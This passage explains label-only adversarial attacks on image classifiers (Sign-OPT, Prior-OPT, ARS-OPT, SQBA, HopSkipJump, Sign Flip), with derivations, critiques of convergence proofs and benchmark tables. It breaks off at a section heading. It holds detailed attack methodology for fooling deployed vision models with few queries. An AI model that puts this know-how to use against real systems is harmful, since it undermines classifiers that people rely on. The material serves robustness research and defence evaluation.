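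A random vector in d dimensions has an average cosine with the gradient of about √(2/(πd)), ignoring its sign. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three values each, that is about 0.002. Half of the vectors point uphill and half downhill, so without the answers their contributions would cancel. Multiplying each vector by its answer flips the downhill ones, and all 200 contributions add up to 0.41. The sum of 200 perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of √200, or 14.1, so the expected cosine is 0.41/14.1, or 0.029. The exact formula is

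E[cos] = √Q · Γ(d/2) / ( Γ((d+1)/2) · √π ) ≈ √( 2Q/(πd) )

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A cosine of 0.029 corresponds to an angle of 88.3 degrees, so on ImageNet the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, the expected cosine is about 0.20.

The sign estimate's accuracy is low mainly because it tries only 200 directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Measuring full distances along the same 200 vectors would raise the cosine only to about √(Q/d), or 0.036, so Ma and colleagues are too harsh, for a fixed number of directions, in calling the sign trick a significant sacrifice of accuracy. For a fixed number of queries, the sign query is more accurate, since OPT needs at least 280 queries to measure 20 vectors, which give a cosine of only about 0.012.

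### Why descent still works

A step along the estimate goes mostly sideways, but the useful part is there every time, and the line search can keep the step short enough for the useful part to win. On a flat boundary the gain can be calculated exactly. Let φ be the angle between the current ray and the shortest direction, and let γ be the cosine between the estimate and the gradient. If the line search finds the best step size, the new angle satisfies

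sin²φ_new = (1 − γ²) · sin²φ

An exact gradient has γ = 1 and reaches the shortest direction in one step. For Sign-OPT, Ma and colleagues show that the average of γ² is

E[γ²] = ( 2(Q − 1)/π + 1 ) / d

which is about 0.00085 for the ImageNet example. Each step therefore removes less than a thousandth of sin²φ.

An attack can make good progress even with estimates that are nearly perpendicular to the gradient, because the starting ray is so bad. A typical random ray crosses a flat boundary at 388 times the shortest distance, and the first step reduces this to about 34 times. The distance falls to about 2.9 times the shortest after 150 steps (30,000 sign queries) and about 1.4 times after 800 steps (160,000 queries). These figures are only rough guides, because real boundaries curve and a real attack also uses queries for line searches and binary searches.

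The same calculation gives a rough estimate of Sign-OPT's saving over OPT. In OPT, γ² averages about 20/d for at least 280 queries, compared with about 128/d for 200 queries in Sign-OPT. Sign-OPT therefore makes roughly nine times as much progress per query used to estimate the gradient, in line with the five- to tenfold saving that Cheng and colleagues report from their experiments.

The sideways errors also don't push the ray in any consistent direction. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* proves that the projection of the true gradient onto the Sign-OPT estimate, meaning the part of the gradient that lies along the estimate, is on average the true gradient multiplied by E[γ²]. This average projection is far shorter than the true gradient but points the same way.

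### What the convergence bound explains

Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on the gradient of g after T steps with Q directions each:

E‖∇g(θ)‖ = O( √d/√T + d/√Q )

The Sign-OPT paper assumes that g is smooth, that the length of its gradient never exceeds a constant σ, and that the noise in the gradient estimates has a symmetric distribution with a single peak. The step size and the tilt β must also shrink as d and T grow.

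The first term goes to zero as the attack takes more steps, but the second depends only on d and Q. With Q = 200 and ignoring constants, d/√Q is about 217 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 10,600 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Reducing d/√Q to 1 on CIFAR-10 would take Q = d², or 9.4 million queries per step.

The constants make this worse, because the proof multiplies the second term by σ. The theorem's upper bound on the gradient's length is therefore hundreds of times σ. The proof already assumes that this length is at most σ, so with 200 directions the bound adds nothing to the proof's assumptions. The rate in the first term is also uncertain, because the last line of the proof has d/T where the theorem has √d/√T.

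Under this bound, more steps can't make up for too few directions per step, but this limit probably comes from the method of proof rather than from the attack. The proof adapts an analysis of ZO-SignSGD, which bounds the chance that each entry of the estimate has the wrong sign, and with few directions that chance is close to a half. Sign-OPT needs only a small positive cosine between the estimate and the true gradient, which is possible even when many entries have the wrong sign. The experiments support this explanation. If the second term described the attack, runs with a smaller Q would stop at a larger distortion, and Cheng and colleagues found no such effect.

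The cosine formula better explains why Sign-OPT makes progress, but it describes a single step and doesn't guarantee that a run ends near the shortest direction. Sign-OPT can stop in the same local minima as OPT.

### Results on 100 images per dataset

Cheng and colleagues tested Sign-OPT on 100 random images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the same kinds of network as in the OPT experiments. They compared it with OPT, Boundary Attack and Guessing Smart, a version of Boundary Attack that favours some random moves over others. To keep the comparison fair, they turned off Guessing Smart's optional surrogate model. The main results are for L2 distortion. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) notes that attacks that estimate a gradient have more trouble with L-infinity limits.

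The table gives the L2 distortion of untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet images and, in brackets, the share of images with a distortion below 3.0.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 23.19 (8%) | 2.99 (50%) | 1.21 (90%) |
| OPT | 83.85 (2%) | 16.77 (14%) | 4.27 (34%) |
| Boundary Attack | 209.63 (0%) | 17.40 (16.6%) | 4.62 (41.6%) |
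| Guessing Smart | 16.69 (12%) | 13.27 (12%) | 12.88 (12%) |

With 30,000 queries, Sign-OPT reached a smaller distortion than OPT or Boundary Attack did with 160,000. Cheng and colleagues report that the other attacks need more than 200,000 queries, about seven times as many, to get below 3.0. But at 4,000 queries Guessing Smart was ahead, and a distortion of 23 is far too large to be useful. Sign-OPT needs tens of thousands of queries to do well on this task.

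The paper labels these distortions as averages, but its text calls the ImageNet figure a median, and the success rates suggest that the text is right. At 30,000 queries, half the images had distortions below 3.0 and the reported distortion was 2.99, as expected of a median. The other entries also fit, since the attack succeeds on fewer than half of the images wherever the reported distortion is above the limit. The figures therefore describe the typical image and don't show how badly the attack does on the hardest ones. They also aren't directly comparable with the averages in the OPT paper.

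Sign-OPT had the same advantage over OPT on the smaller datasets. On MNIST, Sign-OPT reached a distortion of 1.54 after 4,000 queries, while OPT was still at 1.76 after 14,000. On CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT reached 0.26 after 4,000 queries, and OPT reached 0.33 after 12,000. In targeted attacks on MNIST, Sign-OPT needed about 12,000 queries to match the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack's average distortion of 1.51, while the other label-only attacks in the comparison needed more than 120,000.

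### Better than a white-box attack?

In the untargeted tests, Sign-OPT sometimes found smaller perturbations than the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. On ImageNet, Sign-OPT reached 1.21 and Carlini–Wagner 1.51. On CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT reached 0.16 after 8,000 queries and 0.13 after 12,000, compared with 0.25 for Carlini–Wagner. Carlini–Wagner did better only on MNIST, with 0.88 against 1.09.

This means that this run of the Carlini–Wagner attack didn't find the smallest perturbations, most likely because of its settings. It can't mean that labels are more informative than gradients, because an attacker who knows the whole model can always run Sign-OPT on it. In the OPT paper, the same attack, tuned for each image, reached an average of 0.101 on a CIFAR-10 network with the same design and accuracy, which is lower than anything Sign-OPT achieved there. The comparison is loose because the two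 papers used different random images and may have averaged differently, but a gap between 0.101 and 0.25 is hard to explain by the choice of images alone.

The result still matters for testing defences, because measuring robustness on CIFAR-10 with this white-box attack alone would have overestimated it at a distortion limit of 0.5. Sign-OPT brought 95% of images below that limit within 12,000 queries, while the white-box attack did so for only 85%.

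### HopSkipJump

The claim of a five- to tenfold saving leaves out HopSkipJump, an important rival boundary-search attack that another team published in 2019. HopSkipJump also builds a direction from single-query answers. The attacker starts from a wrong-label point on the decision boundary, adds small random vectors to it and queries the label of each result. The attacker uses these labels to estimate which way the boundary faces, moves the point accordingly and then uses binary search to bring it back to the boundary, closer to the original image.

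In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues compared Sign-OPT with HopSkipJump on MNIST and CIFAR-10 only, and found that the two attacks needed about the same number of queries. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and in some cases ended with a smaller distortion. The researchers suggest that this is because HopSkipJump's gradient estimate is noisier. The sign query explains Sign-OPT's large gain over OPT, but it didn't give Sign-OPT a clear lead over HopSkipJump, a boundary-search attack that uses a similar trick.

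Ma and colleagues later found much the same pattern on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. In untargeted attacks on a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches, HopSkipJump had an average L2 distortion of 19.4 after 2,000 queries, compared with 25.3 for Sign-OPT. Sign-OPT's distortion was slightly lower than HopSkipJump's by 5,000 queries, and at 10,000 it was 4.6, compared with 5.6 for HopSkipJump. In targeted attacks on the same network, Sign-OPT had the lower distortion from the start, but the gap was small by 20,000 queries, with Sign-OPT at 8.3 and HopSkipJump at 8.9. SVM-OPT did a little worse than Sign-OPT in the untargeted test, with 5.1 after 10,000 queries, and noticeably worse in the targeted one, with 10.3 after 20,000.

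The target model made a much larger difference than the choice between these attacks. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT's average distortion was 4.8 on the network ResNet-101 and 35.7 on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which Ma and colleagues turned into a classifier with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Only 19.4% of the CLIP images were below the distortion limit of 12.3. The two tests used different images, and Ma and colleagues don't explain the gap. On CLIP, the distortion fell from 58.2 to 40.3 between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, but by less than 5 over the next 5,000.

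## Adding surrogate models and momentum to Sign-OPT

Sign-OPT's gradient estimates are poor because 200 random vectors cover very little of a space with 150,528 dimensions. An attacker who has a surrogate model, meaning a classifier similar to the target, can add a better guess to the random vectors. Prior-Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT, which Ma and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, compute a gradient on the surrogate and use it as a guess at the target's gradient. This guess is called a transfer prior, or prior for short.

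An attacker can also make better use of earlier steps. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* introduced ARS-OPT, which adds momentum to Sign-OPT, and PARS-OPT, which also uses priors.

### A gradient from the surrogate

The attacker wants the gradient of ĝ, the surrogate's own boundary distance. But ĝ comes out of a binary search, and a series of yes-or-no decisions has no derivative. Ma and colleagues therefore differentiate a margin loss instead:

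h(θ, λ) = Ẑ_y − the largest other Ẑ, at the point x₀ + λ·θ/‖θ‖

where Ẑ stands for the surrogate's logits and y for the original class. The loss is positive where the surrogate predicts the original label, zero on its boundary and negative beyond it. The attacker finds λ₀ = ĝ(θ) by binary search on the surrogate, which uses no queries to the target. They then hold λ₀ fixed and compute the gradient of h with respect to θ.

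This works because the end of the ray lies exactly on the surrogate's boundary. Suppose the attacker tilts the ray slightly and keeps its length the same. If the end crosses into the wrong-label region, h drops below zero. The tilted ray also reaches the boundary sooner, so ĝ drops too. If the end falls short of the boundary, both rise. For small tilts the two changes are proportional, and Ma and colleagues prove that

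∇ĝ(θ) = −∇_θ h / (∂h/∂λ)

Since h falls as the ray crosses the boundary, ∂h/∂λ is negative and the two gradients point the same way.

In the two-pixel example, let the surrogate's margin be 5 − 3a − 4b. Along θ = (1, 0), the boundary is at λ₀ = 5/3. There the gradient of h with respect to θ is (0, −20/3), and h falls by 3 for each unit of distance. Dividing the gradient by 3 gives (0, −20/9), the slope that OPT had to measure with two binary searches on the target.

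The proof needs ∂h/∂λ to be nonzero, which fails if the ray is tangent to the boundary, as at the edge of the disc in the earlier example. A more common problem, in targeted attacks, is that a ray that reaches the target class in the target model may never reach it in the surrogate. In that case, Ma and colleagues aim for whatever wrong class the surrogate predicts slightly beyond the target model's boundary distance, so the prior may describe the boundary of a different class.

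### Combining priors with random vectors

Suppose the attacker has s priors and adds q − s random vectors. The best estimate they can build from these q vectors is the projection of the true gradient onto their span, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. If the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the projection is

v = Σ (∇g · pᵢ) pᵢ + Σ (∇g · uⱼ) uⱼ

where the pᵢ come from the priors and the uⱼ from the random vectors. The weight of each vector is the slope of g along it.

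The attacker makes the vectors perpendicular using the Gram–Schmidt method. Starting with the priors, they subtract from each vector the parts that lie along earlier ones, then rescale what is left to length 1. If two surrogates give (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the second becomes (0, 1). Without this step, the estimate would count the part the vectors share twice. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway, but priors from similar models often aren't.

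Measuring every slope by binary search would take too many queries, so both attacks approximate the projection.

Prior-Sign-OPT uses one sign query for each vector, whether prior or random, and adds the vector with a weight of +1 or −1. This takes no more queries than Sign-OPT, but it gives the prior too little influence. The 199 random vectors add up to a vector of length about 14, while the prior has length 1 however good it is.

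Prior-OPT first combines the random vectors by their signs, as Sign-OPT does, and rescales the sum to a single vector w of length 1. It then measures the slope of g along w and along each prior:

v = Σ [g(θ + βpᵢ) − g(θ)]/β · pᵢ + [g(θ + βw) − g(θ)]/β · w

With one prior and 14 queries per binary search, an estimate takes about 227 queries instead of 200. The extra queries make the prior's weight reflect its quality.

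### What a prior of similarity 0.1 is worth

Let α be the cosine between the prior and the true gradient, and let c be the average cosine of a random vector, about √(2/(πd)). With one prior, the formulas that Ma and colleagues derive for the expected cosine of each estimate are approximately

Sign-OPT: √q · c

Prior-Sign-OPT: [ |α| + (q − 1)·√(1 − α²)·c ] / √q

Prior-OPT: √( α² + (q − 1)·(1 − α²)·c² )

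The last expression is a lower bound, but the upper bound is almost the same here. For a 224 by 224 colour image and q = 200, c is 0.00206 and √q is 14.14. Sign-OPT gets 0.029, as before. With a prior whose similarity is 0.1, Prior-Sign-OPT gets (0.1 + 0.407)/14.14 = 0.036, and Prior-OPT gets √(0.01 + 0.00083) = 0.104.

On a flat boundary, the progress of a step grows with the square of this cosine. With a prior whose similarity to the true gradient is only 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees, Prior-OPT therefore makes about 13 times as much progress per step as Sign-OPT and uses about 13% more queries.

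The same prior helps much less on CIFAR-10, where an image has only 3,072 values and random vectors already do fairly well. The three cosines are 0.20, 0.21 and 0.23. Prior-OPT makes about 1.2 times as much progress per step as Sign-OPT, but the extra queries offset more than half of that gain.

### When the prior is bad

If the prior is perpendicular to the true gradient, Prior-OPT measures a slope near zero along the prior and gives it almost no weight. The attacker then relies on Sign-OPT's estimate from 199 vectors and has wasted a few dozen queries. A prior that points the wrong way does no harm, because its measured slope is negative and the formula reverses the prior's direction.

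Ma and colleagues calculate that one prior improves Prior-OPT's estimate if α² is above 2/(πd). On ImageNet, α only has to exceed 0.002, which is about the value for a random vector. But their comparison leaves out the queries used by the extra binary searches. If each search takes 14 queries, α has to be above roughly 0.01 on ImageNet and 0.08 on CIFAR-10 for Prior-OPT to make more progress per query than Sign-OPT.

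Prior-Sign-OPT loses even less from a useless prior, but it makes poor use of a good one. With a perfect prior, its expected cosine is only 1/√200, or about 0.07, because the other 199 vectors keep their full weight. On CIFAR-10, this is lower than with no prior, and Prior-Sign-OPT beats Sign-OPT only if α is between about 0.014 and 0.61.

The finite differences in Prior-OPT also reintroduce a problem from OPT, where a jump in g can make a measured slope far too large. Ma and colleagues limit this error by capping the length of the gradient estimate.

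### Untargeted results depend on the surrogate

Ma and colleagues attacked eight undefended ImageNet networks on 1,000 images, and CLIP on another 1,000. The table shows some of the average L2 distortions after 10,000 queries. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, Swin is a transformer, and ConViT is a transformer with some convolution-like behaviour.

| Target | Surrogate | Sign-OPT (no surrogate) | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
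|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 4.75 | 3.02 | 2.16 |
| Vision Transformer | ResNet-50 | 4.57 | 4.85 | 5.20 |
| Vision Transformer | ConViT | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.75 |
| Vision Transformer | both | 4.57 | 3.97 | 3.61 |
| Swin | ResNet-50 | 9.90 | 9.25 | 9.62 |
| Swin | both | 9.90 | 6.33 | 4.90 |
| CLIP | ResNet-50 | 35.71 | 29.52 | 18.15 |
| CLIP | both | 35.71 | 22.74 | 10.43 |

A surrogate from the same family as the target helps a lot. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Prior-OPT cut the distortion on ResNet-101 by more than half. The same surrogate made the attack on the Vision Transformer slightly worse than using none. Prior-OPT's distortion there was lower than Sign-OPT's at 2,000 queries (22.7 against 25.3) but higher at 5,000. The extra binary searches could explain much of this, since they leave fewer steps for the same number of queries.

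An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can use several surrogates and weight them by the measured slopes. On Swin, going from one surrogate to five cut Prior-OPT's distortion from 9.6 to 2.6. On ResNet-101, where the first surrogate was already a good match, distortion fell only from 2.16 to 1.61, and the fifth surrogate gave no further reduction.

Priors made the largest difference on CLIP, where Sign-OPT had almost stopped improving. With five surrogates, Prior-OPT brought 89.8% of images below the distortion limit of 12.3, compared with 19.4% for Sign-OPT. This is surprising because the surrogates were trained very differently from CLIP, using ImageNet labels instead of images with text. However, the test used only images that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly, which probably excluded many images that the models disagree on.

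Prior-OPT was no longer the best attack when Ma and colleagues attacked four networks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 surrogate. Prior-Sign-OPT and SQBA, an earlier attack that also uses a surrogate, performed best. Part of the reason may be the smaller gain that the cosine formulas predict for small images.

The surrogate can also supply the starting direction. Ma and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack, on the surrogate and started the search in the direction of the resulting image. On the Vision Transformer, with ConViT as the surrogate, this lowered Prior-OPT's distortion after 1,000 queries from 26.6 to 8.7. The advantage fades with more queries. On Inception-v4, the PGD start halved the distortion at 1,000 queries but left it higher at 10,000 (4.55 against 4.03). Starting from the PGD direction may lead the search into a worse local minimum.

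### Targeted attacks favour the cruder method

In targeted attacks, Prior-OPT did better than Prior-Sign-OPT only with few queries. On Inception-v4 with two surrogates, Prior-OPT had a distortion of 42.6 after 2,000 queries, compared with 49.4 for Prior-Sign-OPT. After 20,000 queries, Prior-OPT's distortion was 18.0, higher than that of both Prior-Sign-OPT (10.8) and plain Sign-OPT (16.3).

Wasted queries can't fully explain why Prior-OPT does worse than Sign-OPT on the Vision Transformer, although Ma and colleagues suggest that binary searches waste queries when the priors are poor. With two surrogates, the searches add only about a fifth to the queries for each gradient estimate, but Prior-OPT's distortion after 20,000 queries (12.7) was still larger than Sign-OPT's after 15,000 (10.1). Adding the second surrogate also made Prior-OPT worse, though it made Prior-Sign-OPT better. Strongly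 weighted priors may pull the ray into a local minimum that noisier steps would escape, or the priors may follow the boundary of the wrong class, but the experiments don't separate these causes.

In an ablation, Ma and colleagues removed the random vectors from Prior-Sign-OPT, leaving only the priors, and ran targeted attacks on GC ViT, another transformer. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the distortion stayed at 51 from about 2,000 queries onwards, and with two surrogates it stalled at 38. Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate, reached 13.2 after 20,000 queries, and Prior-Sign-OPT with two surrogates and random vectors reached 11.4. The random vectors are poor guesses, but they let the attack keep improving after the priors stop helping.

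### SQBA and very small query budgets

Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, use a surrogate in a simpler way. Their attack, SQBA, moves along the boundary like HopSkipJump and combines two gradients:

β · (surrogate gradient) + (1 − β) · (estimate from random vectors)

with both scaled to length 1. In practice β is a switch. It starts at 1, so the attack follows only the surrogate. At each step the attacker computes several surrogate gradients and keeps the one that leads closest to the original image while the label stays wrong. Once the steps become small, which suggests that the surrogate has no more to offer, β changes to 0 and the attack continues with HopSkipJump's estimate. The threshold for the switch is an empirical choice, and SQBA never measures how well the surrogate matches the target.

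This works well when queries are very scarce. Park and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the perturbation's L2 length was at most a tenth of the image's. Against VGG-16 on ImageNet, SQBA with a ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded on 65.5% of images within 100 queries and 80.9% within 1,000. The best attack without a surrogate reached 11.4% and 40.8%. The comparison at 100 queries mostly measures how well the surrogate's adversarial example transfers, since Sign-OPT needs more queries than that for a single gradient estimate.

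In Ma and colleagues' tests on ResNet-101, SQBA brought 78.7% of images below the limit within 1,000 queries, compared with 42.0% for Prior-OPT. But Prior-OPT reached 94.6% when it also started from an adversarial example for the surrogate, which is the fairer comparison because SQBA always starts from one. After 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT had a lower distortion than SQBA even without this start, 2.16 against 3.56.

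SQBA's advantage shrank when the target had been trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust, a defense called adversarial training. Against a defended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SQBA using a surrogate without such training succeeded on 22.5% of images within 1,000 queries, compared with 22.1% for HopSkipJump. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the attack performs worse when the surrogate's gradients disagree with the target's.

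Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the attacker adversarially trained surrogates. Prior-OPT with two of these surrogates performed best against defended models on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the surrogates and targets were all versions of ResNet-50, so the test assumes an attacker who can guess both the architecture and the defence.

### Momentum and the look-ahead direction

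Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT discard each gradient estimate after one step. ARS-OPT keeps a running record of them, following Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a standard way to speed up gradient descent.

The attacker keeps two directions. The main one, θ, becomes the adversarial example at the end. The auxiliary one, m, starts equal to θ and accumulates the gradient estimates. At each step the attacker mixes the two into a look-ahead direction

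θ̃ = (1 − a)·θ + a·m

with a between 0 and 1. If θ = (1, 0.2), m = (1, 0.6) and a = 0.5, the look-ahead direction is (1, 0.4), which is where the search already seems to be heading. The attacker estimates the gradient there rather than at θ, then updates both directions:

θ_new = θ̃ − (1/L̂)·g₁

m_new = m − (ζ/a)·g₂

Here L̂ is an upper estimate of how quickly the gradient changes, and the small number ζ depends on d, q and L̂.

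Both g₁ and g₂ come from the same queries. The attacker makes a Sign-OPT estimate, scales it to a vector v of length 1, and measures the slope of g along v by binary search. Multiplying v by this slope gives g₁, the projection of the true gradient onto v. This estimate is biased. With 200 vectors and a 224 by 224 image, its average is 0.00085 times the true gradient. The attacker then multiplies g₁ by the inverse of that number, about 1,180, to get g₂, whose average equals the true gradient.

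A single g₂ is a bad estimate, typically 34 times as long as the true gradient and almost perpendicular to it. The factor ζ/a limits how far m moves, and the errors perpendicular to the gradient can cancel over many steps. PARS-OPT adds priors as Prior-OPT does. It measures the slopes along the priors directly, so it scales up only the random part of g₂.

### The O(1/T²) rate

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* proves that the gap between the current distance and the smallest possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T steps. The paper's analysis gives Sign-OPT a slower rate of (ln T)/T. The theorem applies to an idealized version of the algorithm and assumes that g is smooth and convex. A convex function never rises above the straight line between any two points on its graph.

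But g can't be convex near any point θ where it has second derivatives and a nonzero gradient. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives at θ. Lengthening θ doesn't change g, so g has no curvature along θ, and θᵀHθ = 0. Multiplying θ by any t > 0 also divides the gradient by t, and differentiating this relation at t = 1 gives Hθ = −∇g. If g were convex near θ, it would have no negative curvature in any direction, so θᵀHθ = 0 would imply Hθ = 0. The gradient would then be zero, which contradicts the assumption.

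Even when the boundary is flat, the distance to it is not a convex function of the direction vector. For the boundary 3a + 4b = 5, the distance from the origin is 1.17 along (0.5, 0.2) and 2.04 along (1.5, −0.2), for an average of 1.61. The distance along their midpoint, (1, 0), is 1.67, whereas a convex function's value at the midpoint couldn't exceed the average.

The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the function that these attacks minimize, except where no small change in direction can reduce it, so the proof gives no reason to expect a 1/T² rate in a real attack. The search won't necessarily get stuck, though. On a flat boundary, for example, every downhill path still leads to the shortest direction.

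Even for a convex function, the bound would be too weak to explain results after 10,000 queries. For ARS-OPT, with the most favourable constants and starting point, the theorem guarantees only that the gap is at most its initial size divided by

1 + (T · E[γ²]/2)²

where E[γ²] is the average squared cosine from before, 0.00085. This reaches 2 after about 2,360 steps, so the theorem can't guarantee that half of the gap is gone until the attack has used more than 500,000 queries. Any case for momentum at realistic budgets has to come from the experiments.

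### What momentum adds in practice

The ARS-OPT experiments also used 1,000 images per target model. The table shows average L2 distortions after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT each used two surrogates. These were ResNet-50 and ConViT for attacks on Swin and CLIP, and two Inception-like networks for attacks on Inception-v4.

| Target | Sign-OPT | ARS-OPT | Prior-OPT | PARS-OPT |
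|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 8.79 | 9.30 | 3.12 | 3.05 |
| Swin, untargeted | 9.90 | 7.21 | 4.90 | 3.23 |
| CLIP, untargeted | 35.71 | 24.02 | 10.43 | 8.38 |
| Inception-v4, targeted | 16.28 | 12.69 | 17.98 | 12.32 |
| Swin, targeted | 19.95 | 6.96 | 18.33 | 6.90 |

ARS-OPT beat Sign-OPT in every setting except untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, where it was slightly worse. Its largest gain was in targeted attacks on Swin, where Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT both slowed down at a distortion of about 20. The paper says the look-ahead direction reduces the risk of local minima, which fits this result. PARS-OPT also corrected Prior-OPT's weakness in targeted attacks, although the simpler Prior-Sign-OPT did better on Inception-v4, with 10.77.

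Momentum also made the choice of surrogate matter less. In untargeted attacks on Swin with only the poorly matched ResNet-50, Prior-OPT ended at 9.62 and PARS-OPT at 5.01. On CLIP, with the same surrogate, PARS-OPT had a success rate of 65.8% and Prior-OPT 51.4%.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of momentum. ARS-OPT also measures the slope along its combined vector and takes steps of size 1/L̂, while Sign-OPT does neither and uses extra queries for a line search. Testing ARS-OPT without momentum would show how much each change contributes. The paper's ablations instead examine how ζ and the convergence bound depend on the number and quality of the vectors, so they share the theorem's problem with convexity.

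The paper reports that its attacks also perform best on CIFAR-10 and against ImageNet models defended with either ordinary adversarial training or MIMIR, which it describes as the best-performing defence on the RobustBench leaderboard. The surrogate was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, as in the tests by Ma and colleagues.

Some of the lowest distortions came from a much simpler change. A variant called ARS-OPT-S draws its random vectors from a space of 3 × 56 × 56 (9,408) dimensions instead of the full image space. Without any surrogate, this lowered the distortion on Inception-v4 from 9.30 to 3.92 in untargeted attacks and from 12.69 to 7.38 in targeted ones. In targeted attacks on Swin, ARS-OPT-S reached 3.79, well below PARS-OPT's 6.90. Fewer dimensions make each random vector a better guess at the gradient, provided that the smaller space contains enough of the true gradient. The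 same idea can be used outside ray search. QEBA, a version of HopSkipJump that also searches a smaller space, reached 3.66 in the untargeted attack on Inception-v4, slightly better than ARS-OPT-S.

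## Sign Flip: searching over the signs of a perturbation

OPT, Sign-OPT and their successors mainly minimize L2 distortion. Sign Flip, a label-only attack from 2020, works under an L-infinity limit, where the attacker mainly has to decide which input values to raise and which to lower.

### Why the signs matter most

The L-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any input value, so once one value has moved by ε, moving the others by ε as well does not increase the norm.

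On a flat boundary, this settles the size of every change. Suppose the label changes where w·δ = c, where δ is the perturbation, w holds one weight per input value and c is positive. Moving value i by ε in the direction of its weight adds ε·|wᵢ| to the sum, which is the most it can add. The best perturbation therefore moves every value by the full amount, and only the signs remain to be chosen. With the right signs, the image reaches the boundary at an L-infinity distance of

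c / Σ|wᵢ|

For the earlier boundary 3a + 4b = 5, the nearest point in L2 is (0.6, 0.8), which has an L-infinity size of 0.8. The ray along the sign vector (1, 1) crosses the boundary at 5/7, so both pixels change by only about 0.71. A wrong sign makes the crossing much farther away or removes it entirely. The ray along (−1, 1) crosses at 5, and the rays along (1, −1) and (−1, −1) never cross.

The gap between 0.8 and 0.71 is small, but it can grow with the number of input values. The L2-nearest point changes each value in proportion to its weight, so a single heavily weighted value can set the L-infinity size while the others barely move. Its L-infinity size exceeds the best possible one by a factor of

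max|wᵢ| · Σ|wᵢ| / Σwᵢ²

If all the weights have the same magnitude, the factor is 1, because the L2-nearest point is at a corner. With 150,528 weights, the factor is about 3.7 if they are random Gaussian values and about 194 if one weight is 388 times as large as each of the others.

An image of that size has 2 to the power of 150,528 sign vectors, far too many to try, but the attacker doesn't need to get every sign right. If the weights are all equally large, getting 10% of the signs wrong increases the distance by only 25%, and getting 25% wrong doubles it.

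### Do corners suffice for neural networks?

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so this argument is only a guide. In *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip*, Weilun Chen, Zhaoxiang Zhang and colleagues (2020) give several reasons to think corners are still a good place to search.

One piece of evidence is an earlier finding that PGD often ends at a corner of the L-infinity ball. It is weaker than it seems, because each PGD step moves every pixel by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, so PGD tends to end at corners anyway.

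Weilun Chen and colleagues also tried random perturbations on CIFAR-10. Random corners fooled the model on 43.0% of images, and random points from the whole ball on 18.2%. Part of this difference comes from size. If the points are spread evenly through the ball, their L2 length is typically 58% of a corner's. The test shows that using the full limit helps, but not that the best perturbation lies at a corner.

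A third experiment suggests that an image has many good corners. The researchers ran PGD from 100 random starts on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and compared the signs of the results. In targeted attacks, for 87.8% of the pictures, no two results shared more than about 55% of their signs. On a flat boundary, the runs would have ended near the same corner. An attacker therefore doesn't have to find one particular sign vector.

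The corners of the ℓ∞ ball aren't always the best perturbations. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) argues that taking the sign of a gradient turns an attack away from the true gradient. Its replacement for the sign operation improved untargeted black-box attacks by 9.5% on average. Those attacks compute gradients, so the result doesn't carry over directly to an attacker who sees only labels.

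### Two queries per round

Sign Flip starts from an image that already has a wrong label, or the target label in a targeted attack. Its difference from the original is the first perturbation δ. The attacker uses binary search to bring this image close to the original, then repeats a round of two queries.

The first query tests a smaller perturbation, in a step the paper calls projection. Let m be the largest absolute value of any entry in δ. The attacker randomly adds α or −α to each entry, then clips every entry to the range from −(m − α) to m − α. If the new image still has the wrong label, the attacker keeps it, which reduces the distortion by α. Otherwise, the attacker returns to the old δ.

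For the second query, the attacker flips the signs of a few randomly chosen entries, which leaves the L-infinity distortion unchanged. Again, they keep the result only if the label is still wrong. The attack ends when m is no larger than ε.

For the same boundary, 3a + 4b = 5, let α = 0.1 and δ = (−0.4, 1.6). The sum 3a + 4b is 5.2, so δ is just past the boundary and the label is wrong. Projection gives either (−0.3, 1.5), with a sum of 5.1, or (−0.5, 1.5), with a sum of 4.5, which the attacker rejects. Flipping the first sign of δ gives (0.4, 1.6), with a sum of 7.6, so at least the next three projections will succeed, whatever the random noise.

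The attacker can't see these sums, so it doesn't know whether a flip has helped. It keeps any flip that leaves the label wrong, even one that moves the image towards the boundary. But projection keeps the image near the boundary, so a flip in that direction often restores the original label and the attacker discards it. In targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images, 24.2% of flips and 49.3% of projections succeeded.

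### How many signs to flip

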